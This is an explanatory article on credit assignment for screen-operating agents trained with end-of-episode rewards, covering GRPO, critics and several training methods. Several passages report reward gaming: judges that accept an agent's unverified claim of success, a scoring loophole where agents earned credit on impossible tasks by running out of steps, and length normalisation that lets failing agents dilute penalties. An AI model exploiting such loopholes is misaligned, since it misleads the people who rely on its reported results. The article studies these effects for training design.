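# Credit assignment for screen-operating agents trained on end-of-episode rewards

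## Why one reward at the end says little about each click

A screen agent, or GUI (graphical user interface) agent, is a vision-language model that operates a computer or phone. In each step, it reads a screenshot, writes some reasoning, and then clicks, types, scrolls or swipes. Changing a phone setting takes a handful of steps, while moving data between several desktop programs can take a hundred.

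Developers usually start by training the model to imitate recorded episodes. Many then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Feedback typically arrives once per attempt. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the standard case as a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 at every step before that, over episodes of 50 to 200 steps. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to the outcome, and so which steps training should reinforce.

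### The training loop

An episode starts with a machine in a known state and an instruction in ordinary language. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes the cycle for a suite of 416 desktop tasks that extends OSWorld, a widely used test environment. A control program restores a saved snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), runs a few set-up routines and sends the agent a screenshot. The agent replies with an action, such as a click at given coordinates, and receives a new screenshot. This continues until the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches a step limit. A script then compares the state of the machine with reference criteria and returns 1 or 0 for the whole episode, with no separate reward for any action.

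Step limits vary considerably. OSWorld originally allowed 15 steps, and later work adopted a limit of 50. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) reports results at both limits.

Writing the final check by hand is slow. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats a training task as three matching parts: an instruction, a reproducible starting state and a reward function. It estimates that an expert needs hours to write one such set by hand, and uses coding agents to write them instead, with scripts that can award partial scores between 0 and 1. The other common choice is a model that judges whether the episode succeeded. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early system for training Android agents, used Gemini 1.5 Pro this way and found that it disagreed with human labels in 2.8% of cases on average.

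Later measurements on other tasks look worse. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a vision-language judge accepted 15.4% of failed episodes as successes on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 27.9% on OSWorld. Automatically generated checking scripts accepted 16.9% and 25.9%. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judging models against human verdicts and found the same leniency, with the models tending to accept an agent's claim that it had finished. On a subset of hard cases, mostly episodes on which human annotators had disagreed, the best judge scored below 70%. So the reward at the end of an episode can be wrong even before anyone tries to divide it among the steps.

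### States, values and advantages

The usual formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which Hu and colleagues write as the tuple $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal O,\mathcal T,\mathcal Z,\mathcal R,\gamma,H)$. The state $s_t\in\mathcal S$ is the full condition of the machine at step $t$, including files, databases, application memory and network connections. The agent sees only an observation $o_t\in\mathcal O$, here a screenshot, which the observation model $\mathcal Z$ produces from the state. The agent then chooses an action $a_t\in\mathcal A$, and the transition function $\mathcal T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The reward function $\mathcal R$ assigns rewards, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later ones, and $H$ is the step limit.

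One screenshot can leave out something important, so the agent's choice should depend on the history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,\dots,o_t)$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the model itself, with parameters $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible action. In practice, agents see only part of this history. For example, Bai and colleagues represented the state by the last two screenshots.

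The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. With a single reward $R$ at the end and no discounting, the return is just $R$, and the expected return is the agent's success rate. Three more quantities follow:

$$V^\pi(h_t)=\mathbb E_\pi[R\mid h_t],\qquad Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb E_\pi[R\mid h_t,a_t],\qquad A^\pi(h_t,a_t)=Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)-V^\pi(h_t).$$

The value $V$ is the chance of eventual success from the present situation if the agent follows its current policy. The Q-value is the same chance if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. The advantage $A$ is the Q-value minus the value, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from that point. Exact advantages for every action would solve the credit assignment problem for the current policy, but training methods have to estimate them from episodes.

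### Four attempts at turning on dark mode

Take a phone on its home screen, the instruction "turn on dark mode", and a limit of five steps. The agent makes four attempts, or rollouts. (The signal with which the agent stops does not count as a step.)

| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open Settings | open Display | tap the dark-mode toggle | | | 1 |
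| B | open Settings | open Network | go back | open Display | tap the dark-mode toggle | 1 |
| C | open Settings | open Network | scroll | scroll | scroll | 0 |
| D | open Settings | open Display | change the font size, then stop | | | 0 |

A person reading the table can see that B succeeded despite its second step and that D made two correct steps before its mistake, but the rewards contain none of this information. At the Settings screen, A and D chose Display, while B and C chose Network. One of each pair succeeded, so the two choices have the same success rate.

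*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in D's case, where a failed rollout may contain many useful actions but outcome-only training gives them the same negative weight as the eventual mistake. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) describes it in B's case, where an episode's success is no better a guide to its individual steps.

### Correct on average, noisy in any one batch

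It would be easy to conclude that training on outcomes alone teaches the wrong lesson. It doesn't, at least on average. Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters in the direction that raises expected return, and the simplest of them, which Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, estimates that direction from the outcome alone:

$$\hat g = R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t),$$

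where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. Each term in the sum is the change to the parameters that would make one of the agent's actions more probable. (A step contains many tokens, so its term is itself a sum over tokens.) A success reinforces every action in the episode; a failure, with $R=0$, changes nothing. Trainers usually subtract a baseline from $R$, such as the average success rate, so that failures push probabilities down. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) gives the standard reason why this does no harm: the terms in the sum average to zero, so a constant that does not depend on the action drops out of the mean.

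*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) states that this estimator is unbiased. Its average over many rollouts approaches the true policy gradient. B's success reinforces the tap on Network, but other rollouts that open Network will fail more often than those that open Display, and the luck of the later steps averages out. The "true" gradient is the one for the reward as recorded, so if the judge systematically accepts a certain kind of failure, the average gradient pushes the agent towards that failure.

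An example with invented figures can help show how many rollouts are enough. Suppose that the current policy, on first reaching Settings, opens Display 60% of the time and Network 40%, and that it then succeeds 80% of the time from Display and 30% from Network. The value at Settings is $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.6$, so the true advantage of opening Display is $0.8-0.6=+0.2$ and that of opening Network is $0.3-0.6=-0.3$.

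There are two basic ways to estimate these advantages from a rollout. A Monte Carlo estimate is the rollout's actual return minus the value at Settings. A one-step estimate is the value of the next situation minus the value of the present one, without using how the episode ended.

| Rollout | Choice at Settings | Reward | Monte Carlo estimate | One-step value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Display | 1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
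| B | Network | 1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| C | Network | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| D | Display | 0 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

The Monte Carlo estimates have the wrong sign for B and D, though their average over many rollouts is correct. Of the rollouts that open Display, four in five score $+0.4$ and one in five scores $-0.6$, which averages to $+0.2$. But the individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4, twice the advantage itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 for this one decision in one easy task takes 16 rollouts through Display.

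The one-step column looks far better because the example assumes that the values are known. In practice, a second model, the value function or critic, has to learn them. Suppose it overrates the Network screen and puts the chance of success there at 0.7. The one-step estimate for opening Network is then $+0.1$ in every rollout for as long as the critic makes this error. Using a critic therefore trades variance for bias. Wei and colleagues stress that a larger batch of rollouts reduces the variance of the gradient but not the bias. Some estimators, including the one DigiRL uses, combine the final reward with the critic's estimates.

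Longer episodes make the noise worse. Write $u_t$ for the term that step $t$ contributes to the sum in $\hat g$. Wei and colleagues assume that the reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the average squared length of each $u_t$ is at most some constant $C$. Since each $u_t$ averages to zero given everything that came before it, the products between different steps cancel in expectation, which leaves

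$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat g\|^2\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H}u_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E\,\|u_t\|^2\;\le\;CH.$$

The variance is therefore at most $CH$, so the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If the true gradient does not also grow, keeping the noise at the same level may require a batch size that grows in proportion to the horizon. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also derives roughly linear growth, under its own assumptions. In two simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the noise relative to the size of the average gradient was higher at longer horizons.

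A bound that grows linearly with the number of turns does not show that the variance itself grows that fast. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) derives variance proportional to the number of turns, but elsewhere warns that no universal multiplier based on horizon alone exists, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the mix of trajectories and how the terms for different actions vary together. The warning seems right, because steps at which the policy is already nearly certain add little noise, however many there are. Still, long episodes give noise more room to accumulate, and screen episodes are long. Zhang puts OSWorld at 50 to 100 turns and 200,000 to a million tokens per trajectory, against 200 to 800 tokens for a grade-school mathematics problem.

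The classical remedy of leaving earlier rewards out of an action's weight is of little use for a screen agent, because its only reward comes at the end of the episode. The remedy works where rewards arrive along the way, since an action cannot have caused a reward that came before it. In discounted problems, it can stop the variance from growing with the horizon.

### What is special about screens

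The problems above also affect language models that solve mathematics problems and get one reward at the end. The standard response to noise there is to sample more answers, but each sample takes longer for a screen agent. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a rollout limited to 60 steps took about five minutes on average, including resetting the machine, calling the model, performing the actions and waiting for the screen to settle. Collecting roughly 10,000 rollouts took 50,000 minutes of virtual-machine time. A single 128-core server can run 32 machines at once and finish that work in just over a day, but the 16 rollouts needed for one decision in the example above would still occupy a machine for 80 minutes.

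*CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reduced the time and memory that rollouts need by reusing environments that were already running. In tests with eight OSWorld environments running side by side, it roughly tripled the number completed per second and cut the memory for each from 2,654 to 837 MiB. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, set-up became about 20 times faster, but the whole batch became only about six times faster because set-up is only part of the time a rollout takes.

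Interfaces also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Bai and colleagues list pop-up advertisements, login requests, search results in shifting order, half-loaded pages and websites that update from one week to the next. They trained an agent on web-shopping tasks with data from the first three days of June, then froze it. Its performance declined between 7 and 11 June, while a copy that kept training held steady. Standard tests leave out most of these changes. *ENVS* (2026) notes that OSWorld assumes the agent is the only thing active on the desktop, and adds notifications, dialogs and a simulated second user to the same tasks. Screenshots can also miss decisive events. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) collects cases in which the important change happens between two screenshots and neither one fully shows it. All of these events add noise to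 credit assignment; for example, if a login prompt makes rollout A fail, training penalises three correct taps.

An action's outcome can also depend on hidden application state. Two phones can show identical Settings screens while an employer's security policy locks the display theme on one, so the same taps fail on that phone and succeed on the other. Zhang distinguishes decision errors, in which the agent had the information and chose badly, from information gaps, in which it could not have known, and observes that most credit assignment methods do not separate the two. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* that even when the evidence exists, it may appear many screens away from the action it concerns.

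The most direct way to measure an advantage would be to return to the Settings screen, try Display and Network several times each, and count the successes. This is easier with text, where a program can feed the same opening words back to the model, than with a screen, where the machine must also return to the same state. Replaying the earlier clicks is slow, and Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* that a replay can diverge from the original episode when loading times or animations differ. They instead saved checkpoints in the middle of episodes. Restoring one took about three seconds, while replaying ten steps took 15.7 seconds in their phone environment and 11.3 seconds in their environment of mock web applications. Nguyen and colleagues saved and reset the OSWorld virtual machine at each step to see where alternative actions led. They found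 mismatches in under 1% of the states they counted, mostly changes of colour or advertising on web pages.

A trainer who controls the whole machine can restore a mid-episode state, but this takes special infrastructure. It stops working once the task touches a live service, because restoring a laptop's snapshot can't roll back a shop's database or unsend an email. Wang and colleagues judged real websites unsuitable for reinforcement learning because nobody outside the company running a site can set, inspect or reset its state, so they built 94 imitation web applications to train on.

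### Five answers

The simplest approach is to accept the noise and give every step the final outcome, measured against the average of several rollouts of the same task. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) works this way, and Wang and colleagues trained their agents with a closely related method.

Bai and colleagues instead trained a value function to estimate the chance of success, so a step can gain credit when the estimate rises and lose credit when it falls.

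If several rollouts pass through the same screen, as all four do at Settings, a trainer can compare the actions taken there. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) as anchoring its advantages on such repeated states.

A fourth approach adds scores for intermediate steps to the final reward. A model either scores the steps itself or checks them against milestones on the way to the goal, as *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) does.

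Finally, a trainer can take situations from recorded expert episodes and reward the agent immediately when it chooses the same next action as the expert. Chai and colleagues train their agent this way on steps where its choice of action still varies.

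## Giving every step the final outcome

The simplest of the five answers is to give every step of a rollout the same credit or blame and rely on many rollouts to separate good actions from bad.

Giving every step the final outcome has advantages that the four dark-mode attempts don't show. A checker that looks only at the machine's final state gives no reward for steps that merely look like progress, so an agent can raise its reward only by finishing more tasks or by fooling the checker at the end. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a large screen-operating agent from Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, who chose final-state rewards partly because these credit every valid path to the goal and need no reference sequence of actions.

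Giving every step the final outcome also needs no second model, which would take memory and computing time and could add a bias that more rollouts do not remove. A developer with enough machines may reasonably prefer running more rollouts to building a model whose errors are hard to detect.

Agents can still game final-state rewards. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, for which the correct response is to declare failure. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARPO* that earlier evaluations replaced an agent's last action with a declaration of failure whenever it ran out of steps, which earned it credit for impossible tasks it had not recognised. When they banned this replacement, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open screen agent from ByteDance, scored 18.2% instead of 23.5%. Training on a reward with that loophole would teach an agent that it can sometimes earn reward by running out of steps.

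### How GRPO scores a group

GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, is the usual way of putting this into practice. The current model makes $G$ attempts at one task and receives rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and every token the model wrote in that rollout shares it. Training then maximises

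$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,k}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right].$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability the model now gives to token $k$, divided by the probability it gave when it produced the rollout. At the start of an update every $\rho$ equals 1, and the gradient is the same as in REINFORCE with $\hat A_i$ in place of $R$, averaged over tokens. As the model changes, clipping starts to apply. Once a token with a positive advantage is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as before, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. Likewise, once a token with a negative advantage has become sufficiently less probable, lowering its probability further does not improve the objective.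 This keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

GRPO replaces the critic with the group mean, which estimates the agent's chance of success from the start of the task. It uses that same estimate as the baseline for every later step, even when the agent is one tap from finishing or has almost no chance of finishing.

In the dark-mode example, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every step of A and B gets $+1$ and every step of C and D gets $-1$. At the Settings screen, the agent chose Display in A, in B after going back, and in D. These choices average $(1+1-1)/3=+1/3$. It chose Network in B and C, and those choices average 0. Display, the right action, has the higher average only because B returned to Settings and corrected itself.

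This would reverse if a login prompt had, by chance, made A fail. The rewards would then be 0, 1, 0 and 0, giving B an advantage of $+1.73$ and each of the others $-0.58$. The average advantage would be $+0.19$ for Display and $+0.58$ for Network, so training on this group would favour the detour.

B also shows a benefit of shared credit. Its "go back" step gets the same $+1$ as every other step, so the agent learns to recover from mistakes as well as to avoid them. Lu and colleagues show an agent that had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript, clicked the superscript button by accident, noticed, and pressed Ctrl+Z. The success rate on that task rose from 25% to 62.5% with training. Rewarding this kind of success also reinforces the misclick, so training has to discourage it through other rollouts in which it leads to failure.

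### What the two divisions change

Subtracting the group mean does almost no harm. Because the mean includes each rollout's own reward, subtracting it scales the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation and by the length, however, does change the training objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified both effects and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes them.

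Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages most when nearly all rollouts in a group have the same outcome. When one rollout in eight succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lone success gets an advantage of $0.875/0.33=+2.65$, about three times its undivided value. In an evenly split group, the division only doubles the size of the advantages, from 0.5 to 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the effect as making nearly unanimous groups louder than contested ones. That is true relative to the undivided values, but the average size of the advantages is still larger in the evenly split group (1, against 0.66).

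*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes the effect exact for very large groups. If $p$ is the success rate on a task, GRPO weights a small improvement in $p$ by

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

while Dr. GRPO gives every task the same weight. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Screen agents never work with very large groups, however. The same calculation for groups of eight gives about 1.9 at 50% and 2.5 at 5%, so the tilt towards the hardest and easiest tasks is much milder than the formula suggests. It isn't obviously a defect either. Both versions reach their maximum when the agent solves every task, and a developer might well want extra weight on tasks that the agent rarely completes, though hardly on those it nearly always does.

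The division by length is more troublesome for agents, because their rollouts vary so much in length. If every step contains the same number of tokens, the dark-mode steps carry these weights:

| Rollout | Steps | Advantage | Weight of each step after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1 | +0.33 |
| B | 5 | +1 | +0.20 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.20 |
| D | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |

D's single mistake, changing the font size, receives a penalty of 0.33. C's three pointless scrolls receive 0.20 each, and if C had kept scrolling to a 50-step limit, each would have received only 0.02. A failing agent can therefore reduce the penalty on each action by taking more steps. Among successes, shorter episodes get more reward per step, so A's quick route does better than B's detour. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how training on successes alone favours short responses,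 while training on failures alone encourages long ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this effect may explain part of the growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Others had interpreted that growth as the model learning to think for longer.

The remedy is to divide every rollout's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. Long rollouts then contribute more to the gradient in total, as they do in plain REINFORCE, but this also brings back the variance they add.

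### When every rollout fails

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. For a task with success rate $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^G+p^G$:

| Success rate | No gradient, 8 rollouts | No gradient, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

At 5% success, about two in three groups of eight rollouts contain only failures and are wasted. Plain REINFORCE would do no better with these groups, because the agent has not yet found anything to reinforce. Reducing the chance of an all-failure group to 10% would take 45 rollouts. At the five minutes per rollout that *CUA-Universe* measured, that is nearly four hours of machine time for one task in one update.

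For text problems, a common approach is to discard groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and sample replacements. Lu and colleagues argue that this suits screen agents badly because rollouts are resource-intensive and successes are rare enough to be worth keeping. Their method, ARPO (Agentic Replay Policy Optimization), adds two things to GRPO.

The first is a filter on tasks. They ran UI-TARS-1.5 16 times on each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and kept the 128 on which it succeeded at least once. Training on these gave higher rewards than training on the full set, partly because the filter removes tasks that score zero. Rewards also varied more within each group, which is more informative because GRPO needs that variation.

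The other addition is a store of past successes for each task. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, the trainer replaces one at random with a stored success. The rewards are then one 1 and seven 0s, so the stored success gets an advantage of $+2.65$ and each failure gets $-0.38$. A single lucky success can therefore keep a hard task useful for many updates. But the stored rollout came from an earlier version of the model and may no longer resemble what the agent does. Lu and colleagues limit this risk by capping the store and discarding its oldest entries.

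They trained for 15 passes over the tasks, about 15,000 rollouts, on 256 virtual machines in parallel. The first two columns below give success rates on OSWorld with a 15-step limit, under the standard scoring and the stricter scoring without forced declarations of failure. The last two come from a separate experiment in which they trained on only 32 of the 128 tasks and tested on the other 96.

| | OSWorld | OSWorld, stricter | 32 training tasks | 96 held-out tasks |
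|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| with GRPO | 26.0% | 20.9% | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| with ARPO | 29.9% | 23.8% | 81.3% | 56.3% |

These were good results for a small open model in 2025. But the 128 training tasks make up more than a third of the benchmark, and the 6.4-point gain amounts to about 24 tasks, so improvement on the training tasks alone could account for it. The results on the 96 held-out tasks support that explanation, since GRPO solved three fewer than the untrained model and ARPO solved one more. In a separate comparison in the paper, where every method gets the same number of rollouts, ARPO reaches 27.3% instead of 29.9%, while GRPO stays at 26.0%. Replay therefore added between 1.3 and 3.9 points.

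### Pooling steps from every rollout

GRPO takes its average over rollouts. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *COMPUTERRL*, take it over steps. They trained desktop agents that combine clicks with calls to application functions. Every correctly formatted action in a successful rollout gets a reward of 1, and every other action gets 0. They then put the rewards of all steps from all rollouts of a task into one set $\mathcal R$ and compute

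$$A_{i,j}=\frac{r_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(\mathcal R)}{\operatorname{std}(\mathcal R)}$$

for step $j$ of rollout $i$. They call this step-level GRPO, but formatting aside it cannot tell one step of a success from another. The outcome is still the only source of credit.

What changes is the effect of length. Suppose a group contains one success of 3 steps and one failure of 15. Ordinary GRPO gives them $+1$ and $-1$. In the pool, 3 of the 18 steps have a reward of 1, so the mean is $1/6$ and the standard deviation is 0.37. Each step of the success now gets $+2.24$ and each step of the failure gets $-0.45$. The totals balance, at 6.7 on each side, so a long failure can't drown out a short success by sheer number of steps. If the success is the long one, the figures swap: its steps get $+0.45$ each and those of the short failure $-2.24$. (In the dark-mode example, the successes and the failures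 happen to contain eight steps each, so pooling changes nothing.)

It is hard to say from first principles whether this is an improvement. Using a fixed baseline of $1/6$ instead of $1/2$ would change the noise in the gradient but not its average, because any constant baseline drops out of the average. The pooled mean is not quite constant, since it depends partly on the lengths of the rollouts being compared, and this leaves some bias in a small group.

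Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 31.9% on OSWorld after imitating successful episodes and 42.0% after a first phase of reinforcement learning. By then its behaviour had become repetitive and progress had stalled, so they trained it to imitate a varied selection of its own earlier successes. Its actions became more varied again, though the score barely changed (41.5%). A second phase of reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.8%, a strong result for the time. Their ablation removed stages of training but kept the pooling, so it shows that outcome rewards added about 14 points to imitation but not whether pooled steps work better than ordinary groups.

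### Choosing tasks and dropping failures

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, compared 100 failed OSWorld rollouts by hand with successful ones to measure how often valid steps are blamed for a failure. Of the failures, 78% contained a sequence of steps identical to one in a success, and about 39% of their individual steps were valid. They also found that uniform sampling wastes effort on tasks the agent can usually complete, since around 60% of the successful rollouts came from tasks on which it already succeeded more than 80% of the time.

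Their method keeps a running estimate $\hat s$ of the success rate on each task and uses it to decide what to sample. Each task starts with 16 places in a round of rollouts. It keeps one for certain, and each of the others may go to a different task, drawn from those with success rates above zero and below 60%. The probability of giving a place away is

$$p_{\text{rep}}(\hat s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\hat s-0.6)}},$$

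which is 95% for a task the agent solves nine times in ten, 50% at a success rate of 60%, and under 1% for a task it solves one time in ten.

After sampling, the trainer discards the failures. Every step of a successful rollout gets the advantage $(1-\hat s)R$, so a success on a task with a 10% success rate counts nine times as much as one on a task with a 90% rate.

Discarding failures is close to the oldest form of policy gradient. Plain REINFORCE without a baseline also learns only from successes, and the factor $1-\hat s$ just gives some tasks more weight. The earlier Settings screen example shows why this still works. The agent opens Display 60% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time, against 40% and 30% for Network. In 100 rollouts, that gives 48 successes through Display and 12 through Network. Display therefore accounts for 80% of the successes but only 60% of the agent's choices,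 so reinforcing the successes moves the policy towards Display. The drawback is that nothing pushes directly against an action that usually fails.

For tasks with success rates of 20% or less, Chen and colleagues add training that needs no interaction with the environment. They show the model the same situation again, ask for seven more answers, and reward those that match the action in the successful rollout. This is fast, since they found that collecting whole rollouts took about 8.5 times as long as generating the same number of single steps in parallel. But it treats every action in a successful rollout as correct, so applied to rollout B, it would teach the agent to open Network.

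An earlier version of UI-TARS scored 16.8% on OSWorld before training, 18.9% after trajectory-level GRPO and 23.8% after STEP. On AndroidWorld, the corresponding scores were 29.7%, 31.0% and 45.7%. As with ARPO, the training tasks came from the benchmarks themselves. The methods also differed in their training input, since GRPO used whole trajectories while STEP used separate steps with three past responses and no past screenshots. This cut the time per update from 46 minutes with GRPO to 26 with STEP.

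The ablations suggest that the choice of tasks mattered more than how credit was assigned. The OSWorld score drops to 21.7% without the sampling rule, but only to 23.0% without the extra answers. Chen and colleagues separately tested removing failures, using a version of GiGPO that splits rollouts into steps. Removing them raised the score from 21.1% to 22.2% on the UI-TARS model and from 29.0% to 32.0% on GUI-OWL-7B, a stronger model that had started at 29.5%.

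Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that imitating only successful trajectories lowered the model's score from 23.5% before training to 21.8%. They used plain imitation, without STEP's weighting by success rate or its fresh sampling of harder tasks, so the two findings can both be right. Together, they suggest that discarding failures does not reliably help on its own. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping only successes wastes the useful parts of failed rollouts and still gives full credit to poor actions in successful ones.

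### Long actions and short clicks

Length causes a different problem when an agent can run code as well as click, because a click takes a few tokens to write and a script may take hundreds. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *OS-Helix* while training a 27-billion-parameter agent of this kind with GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), the same close relative of GRPO that Wang and colleagues used in *CUA-Gym*.

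GRPO computes a probability ratio for each token, while GSPO computes one for a whole training sample by averaging the logarithms of the token ratios and exponentiating the result. GSPO then clips the sample as a whole. If a sample contains three clicks of 20 tokens each and one script of 440 tokens, the script has 88% of the weight in the average. It therefore largely determines whether clipping removes the sample from the update and in which direction the update goes, even though it is only one of four actions.

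Yang and colleagues average in two stages. They first take the mean log-ratio $\bar\delta_{i,k}$ over the tokens of each step $k$ and then average over the $K_i$ steps of the sample:

$$w_i^{\text{step}}=\exp\Big(\frac1{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\bar\delta_{i,k}\Big).$$

The script's share is now 25%. Because the gradient passes through this ratio, the script's tokens together also get a quarter of the weight in the update. Yang and colleagues add that this doesn't make the gradients of long and short actions equal in size, since the gradients of individual tokens differ.

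Both versions used the same starting model, data, rewards and training budget. Before reinforcement learning, the agent scored 62.75% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld, and 27.9% of its actions ran code. Standard GSPO lowered the score to 60.47% and raised the share of code actions to 40.0%. The step-balanced ratio raised the score to 66.44% and left the share of code actions near its starting level, at 26.1%. The final gap between the two versions was about 22 of the 361 tasks. Both runs used outcome-based advantages, and changing only how the objective adds up tokens turned a loss into a gain. Crude credit therefore doesn't explain every failure of outcome-based training.

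### Shared outcomes at scale

Qwen-CUA, released in August 2026, is the best available evidence of how capable an agent can become when every step is given the same final outcome. The model has 397 billion parameters, with 17 billion active per token, and operates a computer using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its developers built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checkers and ran them on a cloud system with access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors.

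Before reinforcement learning, the developers tried each candidate task eight times and kept those with between one and seven successes. During training they collected up to 20 rollouts per task and used the first 16 valid ones. A rollout's reward may be a fraction if the task allows partial completion. Its advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token the model wrote in the rollout gets that advantage. Groups with uniform rewards remain in the batch but contribute nothing. The developers split long episodes into several training samples to fit the model's memory and gave each sample the full final reward. They note that this splitting doesn't create step-level credit.

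The main difference from GRPO is in the clipping. SAPO (Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization) replaces the hard limits with a smooth gate that multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w=4\,q(1-q),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(\rho-1)}}.$$

The weight is 1 when the token's probability has not changed ($\rho=1$). If the probability has doubled, the weight for a token with a positive advantage falls to 0.79, whereas ordinary clipping would cut off the gradient entirely. The constant $\tau$ is 1.0 for positive advantages and 1.05 for the rest, so the influence of failures fades slightly faster as the model changes. The developers argue that making a token less likely is more destabilising than making it more likely, because it raises the probability of many alternatives at once. Qwen-CUA reached its results while still dividing the objective by both the standard deviation and the number of tokens,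 the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes.

A full run consists of 1,000 updates on 128 tasks each, or up to two million rollouts, more than a hundred times as many as ARPO used. A full run took about five days on 512 Nvidia H200 processors.

Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, against 73.3% for Qwen3.7, the general model its developers used as a baseline. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of longer workflows, it fully completed 18.5% of the tasks, although its average score with credit for partial progress was 48.4%. Its episodes there averaged 219 turns, compared with 14 on OSWorld-Verified, and training had capped episodes at 100 turns. Weak credit assignment over long episodes could be one cause of the low completion rate, but so could the training limit or the difficulty of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, a general model from Anthropic, completed only 20.3% of them in the same comparison.

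Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the score on the easier benchmark too. In the final training run, the score on a separate set of held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 by the end. The developers picked the version with the peak score on those tasks, which inflates the figure slightly. The last stage of outcome-based training therefore added about three points to an agent that was already good. Much of the rest came from earlier training on human demonstrations in specialised software and on stronger models' solutions to tasks that earlier versions had failed. Earlier rounds of reinforcement learning also contributed, since the developers used the model from each round to decide which demonstrations to replace and which tasks to train on next. *Qwen-CUA* does not report how much of the score came from those rounds.

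## Learning a value function to score each step

Qwen-CUA's developers could accept crude credit assignment because they had the computing capacity for up to two million rollouts. A developer with fewer machines may prefer to train a value function, or critic, and compare its estimates of the chance of success before and after each step.

A critic makes better use of experience than GRPO's group mean. The group mean comes from a handful of rollouts of one task and is discarded after the update, whereas a critic learns from every rollout of every task. For example, many phone tasks pass through Settings. If the agent has often got lost in the Network menu while looking for the wallpaper, the critic can use that experience to score steps when the task is to turn on dark mode. A critic also doesn't need a group of rollouts for each task, so eight rollouts can cover eight tasks.

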